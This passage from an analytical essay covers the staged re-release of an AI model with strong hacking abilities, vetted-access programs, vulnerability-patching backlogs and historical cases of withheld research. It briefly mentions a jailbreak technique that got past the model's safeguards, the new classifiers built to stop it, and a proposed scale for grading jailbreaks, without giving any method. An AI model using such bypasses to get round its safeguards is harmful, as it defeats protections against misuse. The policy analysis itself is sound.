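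Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These partners were American organisations. According to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

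By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more ordinary programming work. Anthropic reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards were never the serious weakness that the order implied.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would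 have scored very low on the first measure.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. The promises were voluntary, and the government had shown that it could shut down a hosted model within hours by sending its owner a letter.

### From invitations to applications

In the summer and autumn Anthropic widened access to Mythos without making it public. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published by Anthropic on 21 August, announced that businesses could scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a tool that checks software. Customers received a list of flaws and suggested repairs without using the model directly, and they could not ask it for an attack through the tool.

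This approach resembles the custodian arrangement for sensitive biological data, except that the custodian gives users data and Anthropic gives them only finished results. It protects against dishonest users better than vetting alone. But a list of flaws is also sensitive, so safety still depends on customers scanning only code they own and keeping the results secure.

On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply to use models with fewer restrictions. The program has three levels of access, and existing Glasswing members moved to one called Specialized Access. Organisations no longer had to wait for an invitation.

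Anthropic released the next versions on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement as before, with one underlying model, strong safeguards for the public and an application process for cybersecurity and biomedical organisations. Vetted users still needed Anthropic's approval, but they paid less. Mythos Preview had cost $25 for each million tokens (short pieces of text) that a user sent to it, while Mythos 5.2 cost $8.

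### Have rivals caught up?

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. That period began on 2 December 2026 and runs until June 2027, so it is too early to judge the whole forecast.

OpenAI seems to have reached this level slightly early. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists cybersecurity test scores of 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. Each laboratory used its own tasks, so the small gap between the first two means little. Mythos 5.1 was an improvement on the model that Anthropic had restricted in June. OpenAI therefore probably had a model comparable to Mythos Preview by November, about seven months after Anthropic announced it, and may have had one sooner.

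The evidence about Google is less direct. The same page has no cybersecurity score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but shows it ahead of Fable 5.1 on two programming tests. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general programming and reasoning skill, so Google's model may well be similarly capable at hacking, though programming scores can't confirm that. Two or three companies with this ability would also not yet be "many".

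OpenAI also chose vetted access. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already vetting security researchers and organisations before giving them models that could speed up their work. The two companies could adopt the same policy without an agreement because each had its own reasons to avoid blame for a major attack. Their shared policy is more stable than the fission agreement of 1939 because neither had to trust the other's promise, but it does not restrain a company that sees more advantage in open release.

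Open-weight models are the harder test, because users can remove their safeguards and nobody can switch them off. In October, Barry measured a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity, which would put the best open-weight models at roughly the level of March or April, when Anthropic was preparing to announce Mythos Preview. This does not establish whether any of them had matched Mythos Preview, because it was well ahead of the models the public could use at that time. Even if none had matched it by December, a lag of this size suggests that one will before June 2027.

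The abilities that worried Anthropic in April are also no longer confined to its most restricted model. Without its safeguards, the widely available Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on the same cybersecurity test, higher than Mythos 5.1. Classifiers on Opus 5.5 now keep the public from using those abilities.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Project Glasswing could make software safer only if people repaired the flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic publishes running totals for open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, by the Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026), records the first set, and Anthropic (2026) gives figures for early November.

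| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a known patch doubled between the two dates, but the backlog almost tripled. Over that period, Anthropic reported six to seven more flaws for each one it learned maintainers had patched. At that pace of repair, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years.

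In May Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because most of its reports were less than 90 days old. Security researchers usually give developers about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. By November, well over 90 days had passed since Anthropic reported the last of the flaws in its 22 May count. Even if every known patch had fixed one of those flaws, about 60% of them would still have been unpatched.

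These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss those patches. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some will be false alarms. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that many earlier reports were duplicates, which the company removed from the November total. But the patched figure can overstate the project's benefit, because a patch protects only the people who install it.

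Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but most of the delay came from the people who still had to reproduce each flaw, write a report and design a repair. Some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down.

Companies repairing their own code did much better than open-source projects. Mozilla fixed all 271 of the Firefox flaws it found, and one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Customers of Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a publicly available model weaker than Mythos Preview. That is more than three times the number of open-source patches Anthropic had counted by November. How quickly a flaw gets fixed seems to depend more on whether its owner has paid staff than on which model found it.

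The nine weeks before Fable 5 allowed useful repairs to some of the world's most widely used commercial software, but very few known repairs to open-source code. Volunteers could not deal with thousands of reports in that time. Most of the open-source patches came later, while Anthropic was still withholding the model's hacking abilities from the public. That longer delay did more good than the first nine weeks, but it lasts only until someone else releases a similar model without safeguards.

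The search also created a new danger, because maintainers, security firms and Anthropic now share knowledge of thousands of unrepaired flaws, and details of any of them could leak. The Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP concluded in a joint report, which CyberScoop described in June, that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI. Many of those attackers would not need Mythos, because public models could already find large numbers of flaws.

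### The case against Anthropic's approach

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". He thought journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims so uncritically that people wrongly believed Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company asked for trust instead of releasing details.

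He was right about the patches. His claim that Mythos was no better is less convincing, given Mozilla's and the AI Security Institute's results, though the Amazon episode supports him on minor flaws. In that episode, Anthropic itself stressed how much other models could do. The company had commercial reasons for both messages, since a uniquely powerful model attracts customers and the company would not want to lose a product over an ordinary bypass. Both messages could still be true of different tasks. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement, but thought the caution was justified this time.

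Limited access made independent checking difficult. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, searched public records early in the project and found 40 flaws credited to Anthropic's researchers, but only one that explicitly credited Glasswing (VulnCheck). Unrepaired flaws should stay secret, so a low public count does not mean that Anthropic exaggerated, but the secrecy left outsiders unable to test its claim of thousands of flaws.

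Anthropic partly addressed this with a public ledger. For each flaw, it publishes a digital fingerprint, like the one Google used for its quantum circuit, and later releases the details so that anyone can check them against it. The fingerprint can't prove that the flaw is real or serious. In June, VulnCheck complained that Anthropic had added no findings to the ledger for nearly three weeks and had left out the one numbered flaw it had described in April. By November, the ledger listed that flaw and dozens of others.

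Vetted access also favours organisations that are already well placed. The first partners included some of the richest companies in the world, and Axios reported that other companies had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A small company competing with one of the partners had to defend its products without the same tool. In June, when about 200 organisations had access to Mythos, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

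Starting with software that billions of people use was still a reasonable choice, because fixing it also protects people who never use the model. The case for limiting access to such a small group weakened over time. By August, Anthropic could offer the model's findings without direct access, and many more defenders might have benefited if it had developed that option by April.

The remaining objection is that a private company made a decision affecting everyone who uses a computer. Anthropic chose the first partners, judged its own safeguards and decided when to release Fable 5 to the public. It consulted the US government, and the AI Security Institute tested the safeguards, but neither had to approve the release. The directive then gave the same kind of power to one government department, which used it without publishing its reasons. Foreign governments and customers had no formal say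 in either decision.

Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be best suited to run large cybersecurity projects like this one. In November, organisations that wanted access to Mythos 5.2 were still applying to Anthropic.

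## How far these cases support general lessons

People remember the fission telegrams, Asilomar, the H5N1 papers and GPT-2 largely because someone argued about them. These cases may therefore not be typical, and may not support a general rule, such as that scientists can hold something back for months but not for years. Even in a well-documented case, it is hard to tell how much the restraint achieved, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

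### Restraint that nobody hears about

Successful secrecy leaves little trace. Joseph Rotblat kept his neutron result to himself, and historians know this only because he talked about it later. A biologist who thinks of a dangerous experiment and drops the idea writes no paper about it, and may never tell anyone.

Other cases of restraint leave records but are too routine to attract attention. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which examines how governments could enforce limits on AI research, cites the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government forbid the publication of patent applications that affect national security. An inventor who obeys such an order gives journalists nothing to report, whereas the *Progressive* case became famous because the magazine refused to change its article.

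Suppose scientists try to withhold something 100 times and succeed 80 times. Successes rarely cause a dispute, so only one in twenty becomes famous, while half the failures do.

| Outcome | Attempts | Share that becomes famous | Famous cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint held | 80 | 5% | 4 |
| Restraint failed | 20 | 50% | 10 |

Someone who studies the 14 famous cases will find that restraint held in only 29% of them, although the true rate is 80%. In general, if a share p of attempts at restraint succeed, and successes become famous with probability a and failures with probability b, the apparent success rate is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). This equals the true rate p if a = b.

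Famous cases can also overstate the success rate. Scientists like to publicise a moratorium that went well, and a breach that nobody discovers counts as a success. If successes were twice as likely as failures to become famous, the same record of 4 in 14 would imply a true success rate of 17%. Nobody knows these likelihoods for hazardous knowledge, so the famous cases can't be used to work out a success rate. They can still show that something is possible, such as students copying a company's model, but not how often to expect it.

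### What would have happened anyway

A release does harm only until someone else would have published the same thing, and withholding a result helps only until the adversary finds it independently. If a laboratory withholds a result for twelve months but the adversary privately works it out after three, the restraint was useful for only three months. Historians can usually find in the documents how long a result was withheld, but they often have to guess when the adversary worked it out.

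How soon others would have made a discovery depends partly on what kind of discovery it is. *Are technologies inevitable?*, an essay on the history of invention, gives reasons for and against inevitability. Inventors combine existing parts, and there are so many possible combinations that people explore them haphazardly. But nature probably has a small set of universal regularities, which researchers can reach by many routes.

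The number of neutrons released by fission is a regularity of this kind, and several groups were able to look for it in 1939. A useful design can take much longer to appear. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas gives the example of the flying shuttle, which was invented in 1733, after people had been weaving for about five thousand years.

In 2015, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Katja Grace examined whether Szilard and the Asilomar scientists had reduced a risk, as people often said. For the study of Szilard, she used primary and secondary sources and two interviews. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that his efforts at secrecy probably slowed the German bomb project on average, across the ways events might have gone. They may have made little difference in the end, because Germany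 fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

She reached a similar conclusion about Szilard's best-known success. He and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb in 1939, and the government set up its uranium committee in response. But the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme, so the outcome might have been much the same without Szilard.

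Asilomar is harder still to assess, because the dangers turned out to be close to non-existent. Grace conducted four interviews for *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), including ones with Berg and Baltimore, according to MIRI. She asks whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes about once a month, and safety rules halve the risk. The rules would halve the harm if the organism caused a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would only delay the disaster by about a month.

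Grace thinks the precautions would have helped somewhat, though the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed. She could not tell whether the participants would have stopped a large part of their research if it had looked seriously dangerous. The conference also had unintended effects. It improved safety in laboratories where newcomers from other fields had little experience with microbes, but Baltimore thought worry about engineered weapons had distracted people from natural ones, which he considered more effective.

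The absence of any known disaster since the H5N1 papers proves little about the NSABB's original advice. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that each paper of a certain kind carries a 1% risk of catastrophe or that none carries any risk. If one such paper is published and no catastrophe follows, the probability that these papers are dangerous falls only from 50% to 49.7%. After 69 such papers without a catastrophe, it would still be about 33%.

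### Wider collections of cases

A longer list of cases would at least include some of the forgotten ones. Maas has collected about 160 candidate examples of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned, though he warns that many need much more investigation. His 2022 essay describes some of them, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and weather control. He also counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they gave up.

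Maas concludes that restraint has been more common than rational self-interest would predict, and more common than people expected at the time. He thinks his list is probably an undercount, because when a government abandons a weapon over its risks or a treaty, people later tend to assume the weapon would never have worked.

Maas's list has the opposite weakness, since it includes cases that were hardly restraint. For example, nobody had thought of the flying shuttle before 1733, so nobody could have withheld it. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. Most of his stronger examples are large state projects. When a government cancels its own nuclear-powered aircraft, an individual researcher cannot build and release one anyway, so these cases offer little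 guidance about withholding a method that several laboratories already know.

The research organisation AI Impacts uses a narrower definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mainly fall on others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then choose promising ones to study. By 2023, Jeffrey Heninger had completed three case studies, on geoengineering to cool the planet, nuclear power, and vaccine trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

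AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the possible benefits of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, and the cost at about a thousandth of that. Its main finding is that social norms can stop even a technology this valuable, especially when regulators enforce them. Scientists have particular influence early on, but so can a single dissenter among them. Climate scientists treated geoengineering research as taboo until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

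AI Impacts acknowledges that companies may not have been strongly tempted when much of the benefit would have gone to other people. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have gone to the public as cleaner air, and an earlier COVID-19 vaccine might not have earned its maker much more money. The project also searches only for temptations that someone resisted, so its cases cannot show how often people give in. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists another eleven plausible cases that the project had not investigated, from fracking to the genetic engineering of humans.

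The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* is closer to the subject of withheld research. It covers cases where private groups coordinated to reduce a danger with little government involvement, and finds only six that somewhat resemble AI development, including the physicists of 1939 and Asilomar. Such efforts seem more likely when the danger is obvious, the field is small, and governments may step in if nobody acts. Support from respected scientists and from gatekeepers such as journals also seems to help.

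These factors are plausible, but they concern whether people make an attempt, not whether it works. Testing them would require counting the small, worried fields that did nothing. Six cases are also very few. If such attempts worked half the time, six chosen at random would split at least five to one about 22% of the time, which could easily look like a pattern.

Many of these studies use the same few histories, so adding more of them gives less support for general lessons than it seems to, and their agreement is not independent confirmation. RAND compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. *Restricting dangerous research* covers cryptography along with nuclear, chemical and biological research. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* counts the occasions when scientists called for a moratorium until they could meet to discuss the dangers. The count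 began with only the 1975 conference and ended with at least two occasions, plus several doubtful ones.

Newer work has not solved this problem. *The Historical Parallels* (2025) criticized AI research for still having few large-scale studies of earlier technologies. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Their conclusions about secrecy differ. Grace credits Szilard with limited or ambiguous success, while the philosopher Toby Ord cites Soviet spying to argue that rivals would stay close behind even a very secretive AI project. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that secrecy can damage the trust that cooperation needs.

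Hatz included only works that made recommendations for AI, so a historian who found no useful lesson in the bomb would probably not appear in her review. But she argues that comparing even very different technologies can provide concepts, show which policies failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, none of which requires a success rate. Ord (2022) is similarly modest about his study of the atomic bomb, offering it as another traveller's account of a nearby land and "not as a map to one's destination".

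Disclosure rules for AI use show why measuring compliance matters. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that every major academic publisher began requiring authors to disclose AI use soon after ChatGPT appeared. Three years later, many researchers were using AI, but disclosure rates were 1% to 2% in the fields where anyone had measured them. Authors had little reason to comply, because disclosing AI use could count against them.

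From the publishers' announcements alone, this would have looked like a success. Nobody measured the recombinant DNA moratorium in a comparable way, though breaking it took far more effort than leaving a sentence out of a paper.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders

A lesson from one field may also fail in another because publication has different effects there. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to judge whether publishing something does more to help people misuse it or to help others prevent the misuse.

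Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a result. If 10 could discover it themselves and 60 could not follow the paper, publication helps the other 30. Adding easy-to-use code would also help some of the 60.

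Defenders gain from publication if they did not already know about the problem, a good defence exists, and people can adopt it cheaply. Publishing a uranium centrifuge design, by contrast, would help a country make a bomb but would not help its neighbour build a better shelter.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse for publishing that another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sensible for a field setting its rules, because otherwise every group could use the others as an excuse, but it is less useful to a laboratory that wants to know what withholding its own results will achieve.

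Disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders, at least after the software's maker has had time to prepare a repair. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the repair to users automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret offers less protection.

The same practice of disclosure works less well for physical locks. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

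Project Glasswing's backlog of unpatched flaws has since weakened the assumption that fixes come quickly. When AI finds flaws faster than volunteers can fix them, publishing the details after a standard delay may help attackers more than it used to.

Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so a warning may not lead to a defence in time. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore expect publication to help defenders less with pathogens than with software. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), a paper about AI systems that do research, agrees that openness may not favour defence against biological risks. It proposes giving users different levels of access, enforced through control of the computing power that AI scientists need.

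Many virologists object that nature is the greater threat. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), one biosecurity expert argues that officials worry about research far less dangerous than the viruses evolving in "nature's gigantic lab". Scientists also told Undark that earlier restrictions had delayed or discouraged lower-risk studies and badly designed rules could leave the country less prepared for a pandemic.

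The objection has merit, because publication can help vaccine developers without making natural outbreaks worse. But this supports publishing the details only if they improve vaccines or surveillance, and the evidence for that from the H5N1 papers is weak. The danger from people who might misuse the details also remains.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argue that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases. AI can imitate people, and society has no quick fix for that. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. The deception relied on people recognising each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up.

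Detectors are an imperfect defence, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. The likely defenders are often large technology companies that could make the same discovery themselves, so they learn less from publication than a small group of fraudsters does.

Some AI researchers draw the opposite conclusion. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that the dangers of text-writing models were a reason to share them, because researchers could then study misuse and guard against it. Openness also lets outsiders see what AI laboratories are doing. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave such wider benefits out of their calculation, so a publication that slightly harms security could still be worthwhile.

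Shevlane and Dafoe's argument also fits some models better than others. They wrote in 2020, mainly about systems that imitate people. A model like Claude Mythos finds flaws in software, which programmers can repair, so defenders have more to gain from using it than they had from GPT-2. But releasing its weights would give attackers the same ability at once, while the repairs would still take months. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging particular lines of AI research separately, since a lie detector and a robotic soldier may affect attackers and defenders differently.
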